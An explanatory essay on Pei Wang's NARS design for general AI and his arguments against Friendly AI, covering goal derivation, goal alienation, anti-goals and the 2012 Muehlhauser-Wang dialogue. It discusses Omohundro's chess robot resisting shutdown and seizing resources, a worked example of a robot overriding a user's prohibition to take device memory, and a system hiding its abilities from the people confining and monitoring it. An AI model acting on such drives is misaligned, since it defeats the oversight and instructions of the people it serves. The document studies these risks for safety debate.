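# Pei Wang, the NARS school of general AI, and its case against Friendly AI

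## Who Pei Wang is, what NARS is, and what Friendly AI proposes

Pei Wang is a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia. Since the mid-1980s he has worked on one design for a thinking machine, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). He also helped to establish the field of artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose researchers want to build machines that can handle many kinds of problem, including ones their designers did not foresee. He criticises Friendly AI, a programme the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2001 to design an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as the machine improves itself. Wang holds that nobody can fix an intelligent machine's goals in advance, and that its conduct will depend mostly on its education, meaning the experience people give it, especially early on.

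### Wang's definition of intelligence

Wang studied and then taught at Peking University before moving in 1991 to Indiana University, where he finished a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science in 1995. His dissertation, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System: Exploring the Essence of Intelligence*, described version 3.0 of the design. He spent the next few years at AI companies, ending at Webmind, where he directed research, and has been at Temple since 2001. *Pei Wang*, a profile by Digital Futures, the Swedish research centre that hosted him in 2022 and 2023, describes him as a non-tenure-track associate professor at Temple. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* lists his later books: *Rigid Flexibility* (2006), which covers the whole project; *Non-Axiomatic Logic* (2013, second edition 2025), which sets out the system's logic formally; and two volumes in Chinese, *An Outline of Intelligence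 Theory* (2022) and *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation* (2026).

The title of that last book nearly summarizes his position. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) describes intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", a formula he has used since 1995. He calls the second half the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR) and divides it into three conditions. The system is finite, so it has to ration its roughly constant speed and memory. It works in real time, which means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value the longer it takes. It is also open, in that no rule limits what people may tell it or ask of it, even when new information contradicts its beliefs or a task exceeds its skills.

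Someone cooking dinner for eight works under all three constraints. She has one oven and no help. The guests arrive at seven whether or not the food is ready, and the phone rings while she is cooking. Then a guest mentions a nut allergy, which the recipe doesn't cover. She can't look up a guaranteed answer or think through every possible menu, so she makes do with what she knows, and the next time she asks about allergies beforehand.

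That last step is adaptation in Wang's sense, a change within one system's lifetime that is based on the system's own past experience. Wang counts the attempt as adaptation whether or not it succeeds, so the cook has adapted even if next month's guests are nothing like these and the lesson turns out to be useless or harmful. A system under AIKR therefore never reaches a certain conclusion or a provably best plan. "Insufficient" is also a stronger word than "limited", because a system with limited means could accept only the tasks it can already do, and the openness condition rules that out.

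An ordinary program doesn't meet Wang's definition of intelligence because it already has everything it needs. A sorting routine, for example, has a complete procedure for its one task and enough computing resources to run it, and it treats the thousandth list exactly as it treated the first. Wang describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", which is called instinct in animals and computation in computers. But he writes that a fixed routine is usually simpler and more efficient when the environment doesn't change.

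NARS runs on an ordinary computer, and each inference step follows an algorithm, but nobody writes the sequence of steps in advance. The system chooses its next step according to which beliefs are available and how urgent each task seems at that moment, so it can process the same question differently on two occasions and reach different answers. "Non-axiomatic" means that the system treats no belief about the world as an axiom. Each belief has a truth-value, a pair of numbers recording how far the evidence supports it and how much evidence there is, and later evidence can revise it.

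Wang's definition also excludes AIXI, which is more surprising because many theorists regard AIXI as the ideal intelligent agent. AIXI is a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At every step it considers all the computable environments that fit its observations so far and takes the action with the highest expected reward across them, giving simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program that generates an environment halves that environment's weight. No real machine can do this, because the calculation needs unlimited computing power. AIXI therefore doesn't meet the definition's requirements that a system be finite and short of time.

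Hutter and his co-author Shane Legg had already called resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong", because people do not normally judge how intelligent something is by the resources it uses. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows has a time limit, stated or implied, and that people rarely admire a solver who simply tries everything. His position is the stronger one, at least as a matter of common usage. His further complaint, that AIXI's actions can change its rewards but not its environment, is weaker. In AIXI's mathematics, what the agent observes next depends on its past actions, and only the underlying law stays fixed. Wang says that NARS and AIXI address different problems, and he does not call the rival definition false. The difference matters for what follows because arguments for Friendly AI often concern agents that look more like AIXI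 than like the cook.

### The school and its software

Wang did much of the organising that made AGI a field. He helped organise its first workshop, in Washington in May 2006, and edited the resulting volume with Ben Goertzel, formerly of Webmind. He co-chaired the programme of the first AGI conference, in Memphis in March 2008, and chaired the 2013 conference in Beijing. The most recent conference listed here met in Reykjavik in 2025. He is the founding chief executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and vice chair of the AGI Society, which publishes it. In 2020 the journal ran a set of commentaries on his definition of AI. In one of them, *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) praised Wang's article as thoughtful and wanted a broader definition.

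The two most important implementations of NARS are OpenNARS and OpenNARS for Applications (ONA). OpenNARS, which Patrick Hammer, Tony Lofthouse and Wang described in 2016, is the reference version, written in Java. ONA, which Hammer and Lofthouse presented in 2020, is a rewrite in C for real-time use.

Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University, another regular co-author, has a separate design called AERA. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues adopted Wang's definition as "one of the anchors of our work". Their prototype learned to hold a spoken interview-style dialogue by watching people. They also barred AERA from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, so that it could not escape its designers' constraints. So one can accept AIKR and still want some of a system's motivational machinery locked.

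The NARS school is small. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang lists eight papers on applications between 2004 and 2022, and the same few collaborators recur through the rest of the list. The two best-known applications came from outside partners who combined NARS with neural networks.

The first partner was Cisco, the network-equipment company, which tried NARS on city monitoring. A tracker followed objects in video, and NARS reasoned over the tracker's output. The clearest figures come from a more modest test on shop shelves. In *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice*, Latapie, Kilic and colleagues (2021) had the system sort the rectangles in a camera image into products, shelves and other things. One scene held 152 rectangles and produced 1,478 lines of input. When NARS received everything at once, its accuracy averaged 46.30%. A program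 that answered "product" every time would have scored about 70%, because 107 of the rectangles were products. Cisco's engineers then added a filter that passed NARS one neighbourhood of the picture at a time and pooled the answers, and accuracy rose to 94.73%. The filter was not part of NARS, even though NARS is designed to cope with more input than it can process. The engineers also reported trouble with real-time performance on large datasets.

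The second partner was NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, with money from the US Department of Transportation. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (Yun, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant for police and ambulance drivers that was tested in a driving simulator. A neural network and radar located other vehicles, and NARS applied background rules, such as giving an alert when a car approaches from either side. In one scenario, a weaving car came up behind a patrol car stopped on a freeway shoulder, and the alert sounded 2.7 seconds before the crash. Most of the measurements are of object detection, which the neural network handled, so they show little about what NARS contributed. Tests with real drivers were still to come.

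Two papers from 2026 deal with a more basic obstacle, the language in which people have to address the system. In Narsese, the rule "if the light is on and you press the switch, the light goes off" looks roughly like this:

`<(light_on &/ ^press) =/> light_off>.`

In *DriftScript*, Brady (2026) argues that such notation keeps NARS from spreading beyond specialists who know its conventions. Brady, an independent researcher in Dublin, wrote a more readable language that translates into Narsese. Its compiler passed all 106 of his tests, and in 12 sample programs the engine's output matched that of hand-written Narsese byte for byte. Across 15 programs, DriftScript used 36% fewer symbol characters and 8 distinct symbols instead of 20, but the programs were about two-thirds longer overall. Brady ran no user study, so it is unknown whether people find the language easier.

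Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, would rather have a language model do the translating. They assembled 1,000 reasoning problems in English: 400 easy ones that take one or two steps, 300 medium ones, and 300 hard ones that take six to nine. Each problem comes with a Narsese version and the answer "true", "false" or "uncertain". To check the Narsese, they ran it in ONA and kept only the problems that ONA answered correctly. ONA's score on the benchmark is therefore perfect by construction, so the benchmark can test translation into Narsese but not ONA's reasoning. The cut-offs are also generous. A frequency of 0.50, which in NARS means that half the evidence is in favour, counts as "true". Gabriel and Wang also trained a small language model, Microsoft's Phi-2, to pick the answers directly. They describe its behaviour as encouraging but give no accuracy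 figure.

NARS research is at the stage of prototypes and tools. No version of NARS is capable enough for its goals to be a worry, so Wang's claims about the safety of such machines rest mostly on argument, with little track record to support them. The same was true of Friendly AI when Yudkowsky proposed it.

### The case for Friendly AI

The two camps knew of each other early. In June 2001, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published the founding document of Friendly AI. Its front pages included a line of praise from Goertzel, then chief technology officer of Webmind, which Wang had left two months before.

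*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses "Friendly AI" for AI systems that benefit people and do not harm them, once they can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and however capable they become after that. Yudkowsky thought such systems might advance far and quickly, because an AI could improve its own design, add hardware, and run on transistors that switch far faster than neurons fire. Any safeguard that relied on the machine being slow-witted or misinformed would then eventually fail. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could control such a machine by force, so safety would have to come from its goals.

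The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard reason for doubting that a sufficiently clever machine would work out decent goals for itself. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill can serve any end, so more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, that is, anything an agent wants for its own sake. His examples are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi and maximising the number of paperclips. Most of the goals one could write down make no mention of human beings, and a world arranged to suit one of them would probably not suit us. This shows only that such minds are possible. Bostrom also supplies the further premise needed to make them likely, which is that goals like these would be easier to build into a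 machine than a human-like set of values.

The argument that a machine whose only goal is to count sand could do harm came from within Wang's own field. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can behave in harmful ways unless their makers design them carefully. Wang co-edited the conference volume that printed the paper. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the ten-minute version he gave in Memphis, describes a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because then it could play no more chess. It will also try to get more computing power, energy and matter to improve its chess, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts in the process. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

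Omohundro argued from economics that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles for ever. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for such flaws and remove them where this didn't take too many resources. It would therefore come closer to maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. He thought the starting architecture made little difference. His claim covered almost every sufficiently powerful system, including, he told the audience, all those under discussion at the conference.

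Bostrom prefers the term "convergent instrumental goals" for means that would help with almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue. He finds "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their other goals, not because they have a drive to file them. Even an agent with a modest goal can keep using resources. In a note to *The Superintelligent Will*, he imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again, as long as no other action would serve its goal better. He writes in another note, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

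If all this is right, an AI's goals have to be correct before it is capable enough to resist its makers. While it is weak, they can notice a mistake in its goals and correct it, but a wrong goal would give a more capable AI reason to resist. Yudkowsky wanted an AI sensitive to what its programmers intended, without needing a rule for every case. Ideally, it would do the friendly thing even where all its programmers had got it wrong. He discusses the stock example of a machine that, asked to settle a famous conjecture in mathematics, turns the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. Everyone who hears the story knows at once that this is not what the person asking meant, and he hoped to build an AI that fully understood whatever in us makes that judgement.

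In 2004 he made the idea more specific with coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It acts where those extrapolated wishes agree and holds back where they conflict.

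## How NARS forms beliefs and goals

Friendly AI depends on a machine keeping the goals its designers chose. NARS derives most of its goals from its existing goals and its beliefs about how to achieve them, and both the goals and the beliefs change with experience. Wang's argument about safety depends on how this process works.

### Beliefs as summaries of evidence

The two numbers in a belief's truth-value are its frequency and its confidence. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, define them by counting evidence. If w+ is the amount of evidence in favour of a statement and w is all the evidence about it, then

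f = w+ / w and c = w / (w + k),

where f is the frequency, c is the confidence and k is a constant, usually 1.

For example, a household robot might watch its user on five mornings and find that she wants the curtains open on four of them. Its belief that she wants them open in the morning would have a frequency of 4/5, or 0.8, and a confidence of 5/6, or 0.83. If she had wanted them open on 400 mornings out of 500, the frequency would be the same but the confidence would be 0.998. Confidence never reaches 1, so later evidence can revise any belief. A system with a higher k becomes confident more slowly, which is why Wang calls k a "personality parameter".

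Now the user's daughter reports on five other mornings, and her mother wanted the curtains open on only one of them. NARS pools the evidence, a step called revision. The mother wanted the curtains open on five mornings out of ten, so the frequency falls to 0.5 and the confidence rises to 10/11, or 0.91. Confidence rises even though the two witnesses disagree, because it measures only how much evidence there is. The robot now has better grounds for treating the question as a toss-up. NARS pools two bodies of evidence only when they don't overlap, because otherwise it would count some mornings twice. If they do overlap, it picks one of the two beliefs.

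NARS gets most of its beliefs by inference rather than by counting cases directly. Each rule of inference has a formula that computes the truth-value of the conclusion from those of the premises. Deduction from well-supported premises can give high confidence. When k is 1, a generalisation from a single case or a guess at an explanation cannot have a confidence above 0.5. Revision then combines many such weak conclusions into a strong one, which is how the system learns. In one demonstration, the researchers told OpenNARS that Michael had sold a car and then become rich. It concluded that people who sell a car get rich, with a frequency of 1.00 but a confidence of only 0.31.

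### One working cycle

NARS stores its knowledge in concepts. The concept "robin", for example, contains the beliefs and tasks that mention robins. A task is new information to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to reach. Every concept, task and belief has a priority, which sets its share of the system's processing time.

A cycle begins when NARS picks a concept by a weighted lottery, in which a higher priority means a better chance. Suppose it picks "robin". It uses the same kind of lottery to pick a task within the concept, such as the question of whether a robin is an animal, and a belief, such as that a robin is a bird. It then applies whichever inference rules fit the pair. Here they produce a new question, whether a bird is an animal, because its answer would help answer the original one. NARS next adjusts the priorities of the items it used, raising those that proved useful. Finally,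 it stores the new question under the relevant concepts if it rates the question as worth keeping, and begins again.

The lottery gives unpromising items an occasional turn. *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) points out that in a strict queue they might never get one, because new and more urgent work keeps arriving. Priority also fades with time, at a different rate for each item. Each store has a fixed capacity, and when a new item arrives at a full store, NARS removes the item with the lowest priority. NARS therefore forgets things as part of its normal operation, and it can forget a goal as easily as a belief.

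A single inference in NARS takes milliseconds, and a train of thought consists of many inferences mixed with steps from other tasks. To predict what NARS will do next, one therefore has to know its history as well as its program.

### From a goal to an action

NARS gets its original goals from a designer or user. It makes an event a derived goal when it believes the event would bring about an existing goal. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang treats the innate drives of animals as original goals and all other human motives as derived ones. Derived goals are needed whenever a goal can't be achieved in a single action, which is true of nearly every goal of interest, including "survive" and "serve people".

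When NARS derives a goal, it first changes the desire-value of the event in question instead of acting at once. Goals may conflict, and Wang thinks it would be terrible if the system pursued one and only then found that it had ruined something more important. A desire-value is the truth-value of the statement "this event is desired", so it consists of a frequency and a confidence, and the system can pool evidence for and against wanting something as it does for beliefs.

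Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021), in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, give the rule for what happens next. The system reduces the desire-value to a single number, its expectation:

expectation = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5.

With no evidence, the expectation is 0.5, and evidence moves it up or down. NARS pursues the event only if the expectation exceeds a threshold, which the designers set according to how cautious they want the system to be. In a version of NARS written in the programming language Prolog and available through SWI-Prolog, the threshold is 0.51. If the event is already happening, nothing more is needed. If it is an action the system can perform, the system performs it. Otherwise, NARS looks for beliefs about what would bring the event about and derives further goals from them.

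Suppose the robot's original goal is that the user is content, with a desire-value of (1.0, 0.9), where the first number is frequency and the second is confidence. It also believes, with a truth-value of (0.8, 0.9), that praise from the user means she is content. From these it derives a desire for praise. The formula Xu (2026) recommends in *Anti-Goal Reasoning* multiplies the two frequencies to get the new frequency, 0.8, and all four numbers to get the new confidence, about 0.65. The resulting expectation is 0.69, so the robot would start trying to earn praise if its threshold were 0.51, but would wait for more evidence if it were 0.7.

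Suppose the user has also told the robot not to interrupt her, and the robot has learned from experience that fishing for praise interrupts people. This gives praise a second desire-value, (0.1, 0.8), which is mostly evidence against wanting it. To pool the two desire-values, NARS converts each confidence c back into an amount of evidence, which is c/(1 − c) when k is 1. The earlier desire rests on 1.84 units of evidence, with 1.47 in favour, and the conflicting one rests on 4 units, with 0.4 in favour. The pooled total is 5.84 units, with 1.87 in favour.

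| Desire for praise | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "the user is content" | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| From "do not interrupt her" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Pooled | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The pooled expectation is well below the threshold, so the robot drops the idea.

When the researchers ran OpenNARS with the goal of being rich, it combined that goal with its belief about Michael and derived the goal of selling a car, with a desire-value of (1.00, 0.28). Hahm and colleagues write that a goal usually has to accumulate support from many derivations before the system pursues it, but whether it does depends heavily on the threshold. The car-selling goal has an expectation of 0.64, so at a threshold of 0.51 a single anecdote would be enough for the system to pursue it. Wang and colleagues accept that such mistakes will be common and rely on later evidence to correct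 them.

### Goal alienation

In a version of the example without the instruction about interruptions, the robot seeks praise, and for a while this serves the user well. As other work accumulates, the goal "the user is content" loses priority, and NARS discards it to make room. The desire for praise survives because NARS stores it with the concept of praise and handles it independently of the goal it came from. The robot no longer has any reason to remind the user of a dental appointment she would rather forget.

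Wang calls this goal alienation. A derived goal begins as a means to another goal and becomes an end in itself, and pursuing it may do nothing for the original goal or even defeat it. This cannot happen to a subroutine in an ordinary program, because a subroutine runs only as part of the routine that called it and stops when that routine does.

Wang took the idea from the American psychologist Gordon Allport. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued against theories that traced every adult motive to a few instincts. One of his examples is a rich banker who still longs for the sea, which he first loved because he earned his living as a sailor. Another is a good workman who can't do a slipshod job even when high standards cost him money. In one of the rat experiments Allport cited, an experimenter irritated the animals' ears with a chemical. A month later they were still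 scratching far more than normal, though a microscope showed no remaining irritation. Allport wrote that each motive has a starting point, but any remaining bond to it is "historical, not functional". Wang (2012), in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, describes the link between an original and a derived goal in almost the same words.

Allport's rivals reasonably objected that if means turned into ends, some people would have a passion for getting dressed. He conceded that people are seldom driven by a skill they have perfected, and replied that the drive comes from what is still incomplete. A child learning to walk will walk for its own sake, and a scholar never finishes learning. NARS has no exact equivalent of this restriction. A derived goal becomes independent because of how the system stores it, whether or not anything is left to master. The human examples show a familiar form of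 the phenomenon, but Wang has to argue from his own premises that it will occur in machines.

Those premises are the shortages of knowledge and resources in AIKR. A system short of time and memory cannot keep a full record of which goal led to which, or consult it whenever it acts. Even with the record, it could not be sure that a derived goal had lost its value when the original goal was achieved or abandoned, since the derived goal may by then serve other purposes, or the original may return. The beliefs that connect goals are summaries of past experience, so they cannot guarantee that reaching one goal will help with another. Wang concludes that banning alienation would also ban intelligence. He thinks a system allowed only derived goals that provably fit the original ones would be a conventional computer, which does literally what people ask and has no intelligence in his sense.

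He also thinks it is often a good thing. People make music and play games "for fun", whatever purpose these activities once served. Many of the best scientists and athletes enjoy the work itself more than the money or fame it brings, and the motives that most distinguish people from other animals are those furthest from their biological origins. Allport's examples are more mixed, since he also used the principle to explain phobias, shell shock and compulsive drinking.

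In a forum thread about the 2012 paper, *Pei Wang: Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, one reader asked whether Wang meant that any practical method of deriving goals must produce inconsistencies, or that inconsistencies are desirable. Wang holds that they are unavoidable and that some are valuable, but the two claims need separate support. His argument for the first shows that no system under AIKR can guarantee that its derived goals stay in line with its original ones. It does not show how far or how fast they will drift, which depends partly on the design. NARS already keeps a limited record of where a goal came from, and Hahm and colleagues note that users can counter the loss of an original goal by re-entering it periodically.

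No one knows how much drift occurs in practice. The 2021 paper illustrates goal management with two small scenarios. In one, a character heading for a finish line meets an obstacle and derives the goal of jumping over it. In the other, a car has the goals of driving forward and of not hitting pedestrians, and brakes when someone stands in the road. Neither scenario shows what happens to a derived goal after the system has lost the original. *Reasoning-learning Systems Based on NARS theory*, which compares ONA with a simpler learning program on goal-seeking tasks, explains that NARS keeps its knowledge separate from its current goals so that it can reuse the knowledge for new ones. These tasks measure how well a program reaches the goals people give it. The argument from NARS's design that its goals can become alienated is sound, but no long experiment has tested it so far.

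### The trouble with "avoid"

In the pedestrian example, Hahm and colleagues wrote "don't hit pedestrians" as a wish for a negative event, the event of not hitting anyone. Many NARS researchers had written avoidance that way, but in July 2026 Bowen Xu, who also works at Temple, showed that it can lead to absurd results.

His example involves a button and a light. When the light is on, pressing the button is followed by pain 70% of the time. Over all occasions, with the light on or off, pressing is followed by no pain 90% of the time. The system's goal is "no pain", and pressing usually leads to no pain, so the system derives a goal of pressing. This is odd even with the light off, since there is no pain to prevent. It is worse with the light on, because the system has a reason to press with a strength of 0.9 and a reason to refrain with a strength of 0.7, so it may press the button to avoid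 pain when pressing is likely to cause it. By the same reasoning, the car could take "don't hit pedestrians" as a reason to drive, because most driving ends without hitting anyone.

Xu traces the paradox to two meanings of "not". A system that wants pain to be absent treats anything followed by its absence as a useful means, whereas avoiding pain only gives it a reason against whatever causes pain. He therefore adds the anti-goal, a separate kind of item for an event the system should avoid. If pain is an anti-goal and pressing under the light leads to pain, then pressing under the light becomes an anti-goal too, and the 90% of presses that are painless no longer count as a reason to press.

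Sometimes, though, avoiding harm requires action, such as turning on a fan to stop a machine from overheating. For this, Xu adds an operation called "prevent". The system may conclude that the fan prevents overheating only from evidence that the machine stays cool with the fan on and overheats with it off. An anti-goal of overheating then becomes a goal of preventing it, which gives the system a reason to turn on the fan.

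Xu tested the repair in four cases: pressing to get food, not pressing to avoid pain, pressing to prevent pain, and not pressing because a press would prevent food. Each run lasted 160 cycles. For the first 80, the system pressed or didn't press at random and learned from the results. For the rest, it acted on the goals it had derived. It made the expected choice in all four cases. Food kept accumulating in the two food cases, and losses nearly stopped after the random phase in the two pain cases. But Xu built a minimal system for these tests, with a vocabulary of a few words, and did not test the old convention for comparison. The tests show that the new rules work as intended in simple cases, but not how often the paradox occurs in OpenNARS or ONA.

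Xu raises another problem that bears more directly on goal alienation. Even the 2025 edition of Wang's book on the logic does not specify which formulas to use for the desire-value of a derived goal. Some earlier work multiplied only the two confidences, while Xu's rule also multiplies in the frequencies. The difference hardly matters for the household robot's first decision. The older formula gives the desire for praise a confidence of 0.81 instead of 0.65 and an expectation of 0.74 instead of 0.69, and the conflicting desire still outweighs it.

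The choice of formula matters more when the robot has to unlearn something. Suppose the user again gives it the goal of her contentment, but she is content after only 4 of 20 new compliments. This gives the robot a belief of (0.2, 0.95) that praise means contentment. Under the older formula, the resulting desire for praise is (0.2, 0.86). Pooled with the earlier desire, it lowers the expectation from 0.74 to 0.45, and the robot stops seeking praise. Under Xu's formula, the new desire-value is (0.2, 0.17), because the formula gives little weight to a rule that seldom holds. The expectation falls only from 0.69 to 0.66, so the robot keeps seeking praise, even though it has just been given the original goal again and has good evidence that praise no longer serves that goal.

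## Wang's case against fixing an AI's goals in advance

In April 2012, Wang put his case directly to the Friendly AI camp in an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, which had published Yudkowsky's founding document. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) records their two-week written argument about whether researchers should work out how to make AGI safe before they work out how to build it. Wang agreed with Muehlhauser that AGI, depending on what one meant by the term, would probably arrive this century and could threaten humanity's existence. But he thought Friendly AI had serious conceptual problems, and that AGI researchers had ignored it only because nobody had bothered to criticise it.

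### Original goals don't settle what a machine will pursue

Yudkowsky's programme assumed that "a true AI might remain knowably stable in its goals", even after rewriting itself many times. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang disputes both that the goals could remain stable and that anyone could know they would.

Wang's argument against goal stability starts from the premise that an AGI must be adaptive, so its goals change with its experience. Two machines with the same design and original goals can therefore end up pursuing different things. A designer could prevent this only by controlling everything the machine experiences, which Wang considers impossible in practice.

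Wang's argument against "knowably" is that a system could be sure a change to its own design would leave its goals intact only if it knew exactly what the change would lead to. He holds that only an axiomatic system with unlimited resources could know this.

Wang told Muehlhauser that a mathematical proof could do no better, because a theorem is certain only within its own theory, and the safety of a real machine is an empirical matter. Someone might prove that a robot never harms its user in a model of her house, but only evidence can show that the model matches the house. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) raise a similar difficulty in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. If a proof of friendliness depends on the physical environment, it requires a formal account of that environment, and physics doesn't yet have a complete and consistent theory.

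All this applies to machines that are intelligent in Wang's sense. He told Muehlhauser that most of the Singularity Institute's conclusions were about agents like AIXI, which he doesn't expect anyone to build. He also granted that a machine could be guaranteed safe if its goals, knowledge and resources were all fixed, but it would then be an ordinary computer.

Wang's comparison with human motives, which have moved far from their animal origins, is less reassuring than he suggests. People are glad to care about more than survival and reproduction, but they are the ones who have the new motives. An AI whose goals moved away from its original ones in the same way might be equally satisfied with the result even if its makers were not.

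### Disagreement and ignorance

Even if designers could make an AI keep whatever goals they specified, they would still have to decide what to specify. Wang doubts that people could agree, since they are "not well known for reaching consensus on almost anything". This argument does not depend on NARS, so it would apply equally to an AI with perfectly stable goals.

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition to deal with such disagreement, but it is hard to specify even for one person. Goertzel and Pitt imagine a man who often longs to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be non-violent. Yudkowsky's method would discard the longing because the man aspires to be rid of it. Goertzel instead proposes looking for a compact and consistent set of values close to those of humanity as a whole. His method would also discard the longing, but because few people share it, so the two methods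 could disagree if killing Martians were popular.

Wang proposes education as the remedy, but someone also has to decide what to teach. He acknowledges in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that education often spreads biases. Human societies cope with this partly because many parents and schools teach different things and no pupil becomes very powerful. Whether the same would hold for AGI depends on how many systems there are and who educates them. Wang does not discuss these questions in the dialogue.

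Wang next argues that even if people agreed on the goals and could enforce them, a machine could still do harm through lack of knowledge. A household robot whose only goal is its user's good might bring her grapefruit juice every morning because it lacks the information that grapefruit interferes with her heart medicine, and changing its goals would not prevent this.

This is enough to rule out any guarantee of safety, but it does less to show that goals are the wrong place to start. A robot whose goal is the user's well-being will stop bringing the juice once it learns about the medicine, but a robot with a different goal may have no reason to stop.

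### Keeping dangerous drives from taking over

Wang accepts much of Omohundro's argument about basic drives. He thinks an AGI is very likely to form goals of protecting itself and acquiring resources, but calls this "only half of the story", because the system will have other goals too. Most people want money, but few will do anything to get it. He writes in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* that the solution for both machines and humans is to keep such goals from becoming dominant. He doesn't think anyone should try to keep them from forming.

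NARS would do this by pooling desire-values, which weighs a desire for resources against any contrary evidence the system has. The same mechanism shows why the task may be hard. Suppose the robot could take memory from the user's other devices, and one of its goals gives this action a desire-value of (0.8, 0.5). The user has told it not to, which gives the action a second desire-value of (0.1, 0.8). The pooled expectation is 0.28, so the robot leaves the devices alone.

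But extra memory is useful for almost anything. If ten separate goals each support taking it as strongly as the first did, and their evidence doesn't overlap, the pooled expectation rises to 0.59. That is above the earlier example's threshold of 0.51, so the robot takes the memory. A firmer prohibition, with a confidence of 0.95, would lower the expectation to 0.35. Whoever educates the robot would therefore have to make the prohibition strong enough to outweigh reasons the robot has not yet formed.

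Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), in *Safe Baby AGI*, give further reasons why a machine might not turn on people even if doing so would serve its goals. A real AI has limited time and many goals, so it might never work out that humans are rivals for resources, as an all-knowing one would at once. It might also see people as valuable partners. And an attack would be risky for a system that knows it makes mistakes. It could be destroyed if it failed, it might give itself away just by gathering information, and it couldn't rule out meeting a stronger AI. These are decent reasons to expect caution from a weak machine, but the argument about risk weakens as the machine becomes more capable and has less to fear from failure.

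### Why Wang would not put safety research first

Muehlhauser wanted to speed up safety research and slow down capabilities research. Wang rejected both the idea that safety research should come first and the request to slow down.

Wang's objection to requiring a safe design before building AGI follows from his view of goals. If a machine's conduct depends on how it turns experience into goals, making it safe requires a theory of how to educate it, and nobody can work out that theory without knowing how the machine learns. Wang expected researchers to learn most of it by working with "baby AGIs", much as people learn to raise children by doing it. He compared demanding a safe design in advance to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals.

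Wang wrote that nobody "currently" had the evidence or argument to ask others to slow down, though anyone was free to promote their own line of research. The word "currently" limits this judgement to the evidence in 2012, so later evidence could overturn it. He also thought that banning research because of imaginary risks would do as much damage as risky research.

The two objections are also more separate than they look in the dialogue. Even if Wang is right that people can learn to make AGI safe only by building it, they could still build it slowly, with long pauses to study each version. His case against slowing down therefore depends mainly on his view that the risks were speculative.

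Goertzel and Pitt made the more practical objection that governments could not enforce a ban on AGI, because early AGI would be too profitable, countries that held back would fall behind, and secret programmes would be harder to detect than nuclear tests. They wanted AGI built before the technical infrastructure became good enough for people with little interest in ethics to build it by brute force.

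### Education instead of design

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang describes how a system like NARS would develop. Its core, which contains the logic and the control mechanism, stays fixed for life. Engineers add the operations it can perform, such as moving an arm or running a piece of software, and may load its memory with initial goals and beliefs. Teachers then educate it by choosing its materials or having it interact only with a tutor. When it seems mature enough, they release it into the world, where it continues to learn without supervision.

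The core is morally neutral, so greater intelligence makes a system neither kinder nor crueller. Bostrom holds much the same view, and his readers usually conclude that designers have to get the final goal right. Wang concludes that teachers have to give the system the right experience, because the same core and initial goals can lead to very different conduct depending on that experience.

Teaching also has to organise the system's memory, not just load facts into it. The memory must reflect which beliefs matter more than others and which questions and goals they bear on, and the system develops much of this by working through the material. But once one system is well educated, engineers can copy its memory into others, which then don't need the same schooling.

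Bieger and colleagues turn this into an argument about safety. The first AGI will start with no experience and only the resources people give it. To become a threat to humanity, it would need more hardware, better software, knowledge or skills, and its makers can control its access to all of these. They can confine it, keep it in a virtual world, monitor it or reset it. Bieger and colleagues single out learning to read and gaining internet access, because a system with both could acquire vast amounts of knowledge. Meanwhile, its teachers would show it peaceful ways of reaching its goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships. They would let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with, and use what they observed to improve the design.

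The argument depends largely on whether problems appear early. The authors concede that a highly intelligent system might charm the people confining it or hide its abilities, but reply that a baby could do neither. They also expect people to notice if the system begins to improve itself radically or acquire resources, and they think a harmless system would need more than one step to threaten humanity's existence. But they offer no test for when a system has stopped being a baby, and people's comfort with a system is a poor test if it can hide things from them.

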